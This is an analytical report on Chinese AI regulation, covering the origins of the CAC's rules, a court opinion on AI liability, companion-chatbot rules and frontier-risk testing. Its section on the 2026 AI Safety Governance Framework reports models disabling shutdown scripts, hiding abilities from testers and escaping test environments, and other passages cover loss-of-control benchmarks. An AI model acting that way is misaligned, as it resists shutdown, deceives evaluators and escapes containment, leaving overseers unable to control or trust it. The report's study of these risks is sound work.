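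The standard uses *anquan*, which can mean "safety" or "security", mostly in relation to content. CSET's translators chose "safety" because the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate attacks, though it does tell developers to check for hidden backdoors and guard against malicious inputs. None of the 31 risks explicitly concerns a model that escapes human control or helps someone build a weapon, although a catch-all item for illegal content might cover help with weapons. Companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, and some of the companies that drafted it are also tested against it.

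### Did the 2019 Principles cause these rules?

At least the first two rules, on algorithms and deep synthesis, were probably not written to implement the 2019 Principles. None of the three rules cites the Principles, but this is only weak evidence, because Chinese regulations normally cite laws and other binding rules as their basis, and the Principles are not binding. The history of the rules is stronger evidence.

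Sheehan traces the recommendation rules to the news app Toutiao, which used an algorithm to choose which stories to feature. Until then, the Communist Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for that choice. In December 2016 Zhang Yiming, the founder of Toutiao's parent company, ByteDance, told a magazine that the app did not need an editor-in-chief and should not push values on its users. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, soon published an editorial arguing the opposite. In 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks.

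Deep synthesis became an issue in February 2019, when a video with one actress's face swapped for another's went viral. The CAC first regulated such videos that November, after a popular face-swapping app caused another outcry. The term "deep synthesis" came from the technology company Tencent, whose research institute promoted it in 2020 as a more neutral alternative to "deepfake".

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery algorithms pushed riders to run red lights, and the article caused a public outcry. Advisers who worked on the recommendation rules told Sheehan that this led to the provisions protecting workers such as couriers.

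The timing also suggests that the rules did not come from the Principles. The CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in early 2019, months before the expert committee published the Principles. MOST did not sign either of the resulting rules.

Some of the rules' wording resembles the 2019 principles, but most of the similarities have other explanations. Deep synthesis providers must have "safe and controllable" safeguards, which is almost the name of the fifth principle. However, Sheehan notes that Xi Jinping called for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable in a 2018 speech, so both texts could have taken the phrase from him. The ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour resembles part of the third principle, but it appeared only in the final version of the recommendation rules, when China's antitrust regulator became a signatory. The rights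 to an unpersonalised option and an explanation closely follow the Personal Information Protection Law of August 2021, which the recommendation rules cite.

Sheehan's method could miss a more diffuse influence. He starts with distinctive terms and provisions in the finished rules and looks for their sources. This works well for "deep synthesis" but less well for a common word like "fairness", which officials could have picked up from the Principles or from dozens of other texts.

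The Principles could also have had some influence through people and ministries. On 17 September 2021 MOST joined the CAC and seven other bodies in issuing guiding opinions on governing algorithms. But the CAC had published its draft of the recommendation rules three weeks earlier, so the opinions can't explain what was in that draft. The CAC also consults many outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred for one regulation, including scholars from think tanks linked to MOST. Sheehan names Xue Lan, who chaired the expert committee, among the notable scholars in China's AI governance debates. Ideas could plausibly have passed from one group to the other, but this does not show that Xue advised on any particular rule.

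The case that the 2019 principles had an influence is stronger for the generative AI rules. MOST was one of the seven agencies that signed these rules, which cite the Law on Progress of Science and Technology, also a basis for the ethics review measures. But the CAC had issued the draft alone, and that draft already included the duties on discrimination, labelling and filing. The later changes mostly loosened the rules and added support for industry. Sun and Zeng attribute several of these changes to comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and Megvii. The lighter approach fits the principle of agile governance, but the government's wish not to hold back Chinese AI companies would explain it just as well.

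## How far each principle has been carried out

Most figures on Chinese AI governance count activity, such as services filed, apps warned and rules issued. Very few measure whether AI has become safer or fairer, so a principle can look well implemented even if nobody knows whether it worked.

### Secure and controllable

Mills (2026) reports in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules* that 796 generative AI services had completed national filing by February 2026. The number was reportedly eleven in September 2023. Mills writes for a small news site and gives no source for the 796 figure, so it is best treated as approximate. A total for the algorithm registry is harder to find and would be less informative, since one app can have several entries.

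The 796 filings show that companies use the system, but they do not measure how safe the services are, because the filing test in the national standard mostly concerns content. It is also impossible to tell how strict the regulators are without the number of refusals.

In April 2026 the CAC told local authorities to act against three ByteDance apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, for failing to label AI-generated content properly. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports warnings and orders to correct the problem, but no fines. The CAC is evidently willing to act against very popular apps, but three cases don't show how much unlabelled content is in circulation. Measuring that would require sampling videos from the big platforms and counting the missing labels.

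Tests of the models themselves are better evidence. In November 2025 CAICT, MIIT's research academy, published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that people without expertise got working attack code from the models in 32.7% of attempts, and that the models resisted requests to rewrite code maliciously only 53.7% of the time. A model could probably perform this poorly and still pass the filing test, which barely covers cyberattacks.

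Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, also regularly tests Chinese and foreign models, scoring their capabilities and safety in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In an early set of results, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, the highest risk index recorded so far had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. The DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models had become riskier and then safer again in every area except loss of control.

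The 2026 results are similar. In May, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise may come from changes in the tests, because Concordia had launched a new version of its platform in July. The index can also rise when models become more capable, even if their safeguards stay the same. And since the trends include American models, Chinese regulation alone can't explain them. Still, there is little sign of progress on the "controllable" half of the principle, in the sense of people keeping control of a system.

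The fifth principle also says that outsiders should be able to audit AI systems. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, graded nine companies on safety. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer its survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Neither did the American company xAI or the French company Mistral. The reviewers had to rely largely on what the companies chose to publish.

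Officials admit some of these gaps. Wang Zhiwei, who works at the CAC's data and technology centre, told CCTV News in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needs regular professional testing for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails.

### Shared responsibility

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article opinion on AI disputes. It is the closest China has come to the accountability mechanism in the sixth principle. The opinion is guidance for judges on applying existing laws such as the Civil Code. China still has no dedicated AI law, as the court noted at the launch.

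A defendant is liable only if it was at fault, unless a law presumes fault or imposes liability without it. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, says judges deciding who was at fault should consider, among other things, how the system was used, how autonomous and transparent it was, what risks it posed, and whether the harm was technically preventable.

Suppose a chatbot invents a fraud conviction for a real teacher. Under the court's rules, she can notify the company, which must promptly stop the chatbot from repeating the claim or pay for the resulting harm. If a user tricked the chatbot into making the claim, the user is liable, and so is the company if it ignores her notice. To hold the company liable for harm done before she complained, the teacher would probably have to show that it had been careless.

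If a self-driving car injures someone, product liability applies, so the main question is whether the car had a defect. Judges should consider the car's purpose, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user had.

The court made fault the default standard for liability to avoid overburdening a young industry, according to the People's Daily. The drawback is that victims must prove carelessness in a system they can't inspect. Members of the court's adjudication committee seem to have been aware of this problem. They wanted judges to restrain companies' urge for profit and make them take more responsibility for safety, according to the court's own newspaper, People's Court Daily. One remedy in the opinion, an injunction, can stop a deepfake before a full trial, but it doesn't help the victim prove fault when claiming damages.

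Chinese courts had already decided such cases both ways. They held the provider not liable in the country's first case about an AI "hallucination", but liable in another case where an AI had made up criminal charges. The opinion should make decisions more consistent, but after three months it is too early to tell. The court also deliberately left open whether AI output can have copyright and when training on copyrighted work is fair use.

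The opinion has only a weak link to the 2019 Principles. The court presented it as a response to Xi Jinping's April 2025 speech on AI and to the new five-year plan, which calls for rules on the responsibilities of developers, operators and users.

### Fairness and inclusion

In November 2024 the CAC and three other agencies began a campaign of almost three months against harmful platform algorithms, including those that overcharge loyal customers or set dangerous delivery times. Platforms first had to inspect themselves. A campaign like this can change companies' behaviour quickly, but they may resume their old practices when it ends.

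The court's opinion gives customers a more permanent remedy. If a business uses an algorithm to charge people unreasonably different prices for the same thing, the business is liable for the harm. But a customer who pays too much for a hotel room must find out that others paid less and persuade a judge that the difference was unreasonable.

An independent audit could detect discrimination across millions of bookings, but no regulator or platform seems to have published one for pricing or couriers' schedules. Without audits, there is no way to know whether discrimination has fallen since 2019. The filing test checks for discrimination only in what a chatbot says, so it would not show whether a hiring system rejects women more often than men.

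There are more figures on inclusion, the third principle, which is about poorer regions and disadvantaged groups. China had over 700 million users of generative AI in June 2026, about half the population and 98 million more than six months earlier, according to China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026). The figure comes from an official report by the China Internet Network Information Center and does not show who is left out. The users could still be mostly young people in cities. Cheap or free chatbots would also have spread without any principle on inclusion.

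### Harmony and companion chatbots

The first principle, harmony and friendliness, is too vague to test as a whole. But "human-machine harmony" now has a fairly concrete counterpart in the rules on companion chatbots, which the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026. The rules took effect on 15 July and cover services that offer "sustained emotional interaction" (Xinhua, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots*, 2026). That includes chatbots that play a user's girlfriend but not customer service bots.

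Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up if someone seems dependent, and intervene in a crisis. The December 2025 draft required a human to take over the conversation if, for example, a user was suicidal. The final version requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. Staffing human takeovers for millions of users would have been expensive. The rules on children became stricter and completely ban virtual partners and relatives for minors.

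Around the time the rules took effect, the companies behind the chatbots Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they were suspending the chatbots' AI agent features. Xinhua gives no reason. If the rules were the reason, some users lost these features altogether when they might only have needed a reminder.

It is unknown whether people have become less dependent on AI. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, not with real people. Repeating that survey in 2027 would be a reasonable first test.

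### Privacy and human rights

Under the companion rules, users can copy or delete their chat histories, and providers need consent to share them with third parties. The Supreme People's Court was more lenient about training data. Developers can generally use personal information that is already lawfully public, within reasonable limits, unless the person has refused. They need consent only if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights. This favours developers, because someone who posted family photos ten years ago is unlikely to know that they should object.

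The ban on sharing chats has an exception for cases where the law requires it, and limits on the state are much harder to find. Wang (2026) argues in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China puts state control above individual rights. Wang's evidence includes the duty to follow "core socialist values", tests in which Chinese models refused or evaded questions about Tiananmen and Xinjiang, and an Australian report that China uses language models in minority languages to deepen surveillance of ethnic minorities. Such surveillance would also violate the principle of fairness.

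Much of the text of the rules addresses social harms that people in any country would recognise, such as deepfakes, overcharging, unsafe delivery times and children's attachment to chatbots. These provisions have little to do with keeping the Communist Party in power, and critics who treat all Chinese AI regulation as censorship overlook this.

But it doesn't address Wang's main point. A law can give couriers rights against delivery apps, or protect consumers well, and still leave the state free to watch them. Under the 2021 Norms, officials are supposed to limit their own powers over AI, but nobody can enforce the Norms. In April 2026, scholars at Nanjing University went further and proposed a basic AI law that would restrict the state's own use of AI and ban large-scale unlawful surveillance. The ban would still allow any surveillance that another law permits.

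### Open collaboration

China has been active on the seventh principle, which calls for broad international consensus. Its 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in 2025, calls for a system centred on the United Nations, with support for developing countries. China and the United States also launched a dialogue on AI in 2026. But Wang points out that China did not sign the Council of Europe's AI convention and declined to endorse declarations on military AI in 2024 and 2026 (the United States also stayed out in 2026). Broad consensus doesn't exist yet, and China could not have achieved it alone.

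### Agile governance

One way to measure agility is to count the months between the first sign of a problem and a rule.

| Subject | Starting point | Months to a draft | Months to the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | Official criticism of Toutiao, September 2017 | 47 | 51 |
| Deep synthesis | First viral face swap, February 2019 | 35 | 45 |
| Generative AI | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 | 7 |

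The CAC clearly became faster, but the table exaggerates how much. The starting points are somewhat arbitrary, and the CAC had already acted against Toutiao in 2018 and face-swapping videos in 2019. By the time ChatGPT appeared, it had a registry and rules on synthetic media that it could reuse, which would have made it faster whether or not it believed in agile governance.

The companion rules took about four months from draft to final text. They have no obvious starting point, because people were forming attachments to chatbots long before December 2025.

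Agility also requires revising rules, and the record on this is also fairly good. The CAC loosened the generative AI rules after consultation, and the companion rules became looser in some respects and stricter in others. But the agencies change drafts more readily than rules already in force. The recommendation rules, which predate ChatGPT, still apply to chatbots.

### Speed and legal certainty

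According to the official report in China Daily, Chinese authorities have written around 20 AI regulations since June 2025, or more than one a month. Large companies can hire lawyers to keep up, but a start-up with ten employees may struggle to work out which rules apply to its product and may have to change the product the following year.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, describes China's existing AI governance as fragmented, poorly coordinated and weakly implemented. Zhou wants a comprehensive AI law that covers AI systems from design to retirement. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Scholars have since written three model laws. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that a comprehensive law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology, and one added that conditions were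 "not ripe".

Lawmakers have instead added AI to existing laws. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI, but the article creates no new duties for developers and is mainly a policy signal, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. Mills reports that the law's maximum fine has also risen to 10 million yuan. That is a hundred times the highest fine in the recommendation rules, and the increase probably matters more to companies than the new article does.

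On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). This could mean a single AI law or more amendments and regulations. The short basic law proposed at Nanjing University looks like a sensible compromise because it would settle who is responsible for what and leave the details to rules that agencies can change quickly. Without such a law, agencies can still move fast, but companies and citizens have to guess how 20 or more documents fit together.

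### More advanced AI

The eighth principle also calls for research into the risks of "increasingly advanced AI". For several years this was mostly a subject for experts, but it has since entered official documents.

The main one is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the cybersecurity standards committee TC260 writes under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's yearly updates as the CAC's way of keeping its influence without rushing out new binding rules. Sheehan and Singer (2025) observed in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that version 2.0, from September 2025, already reflected growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

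TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* on 14 September 2026. The framework's five principles include "agile governance" and preventing loss of control. It warns that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its development could outpace people's ability to predict and control it. It also describes reported cases in which models disabled a shutdown script, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. This is much more specific than the 2019 text, but the framework is guidance and sets no penalty for companies that ignore it.

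The reuse of "agile governance" suggests that the idea lasted, but not that TC260 took it from the expert committee. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 wrote the first two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework to carry out the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative.

Testing has also moved towards these risks. In its November 2025 report, CAICT gave loss of control from very advanced AI a "medium-low" priority because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. By February 2026, it had added deception, self-awareness and loss of control to its safety benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Testing alone doesn't make a model safer, but regulators would find it hard to set limits on these risks without measuring them.

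China has a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 (Concordia AI, *AI Safety in China #19*, 2025). In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the launch a pivotal moment for the governance of advanced AI in China, but expect the association to face substantial challenges at home.

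In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on AI risk. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. An essay in Qiushi can prepare officials for a change of policy, but it does not itself change policy.

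It is less clear how China would respond to a dangerous model. Zhou Hui has proposed giving the State Council explicit legal power to suspend the development or use of extremely risky AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. But Zhou lists this as a step to take after China passes a comprehensive AI law, which it has not yet done.
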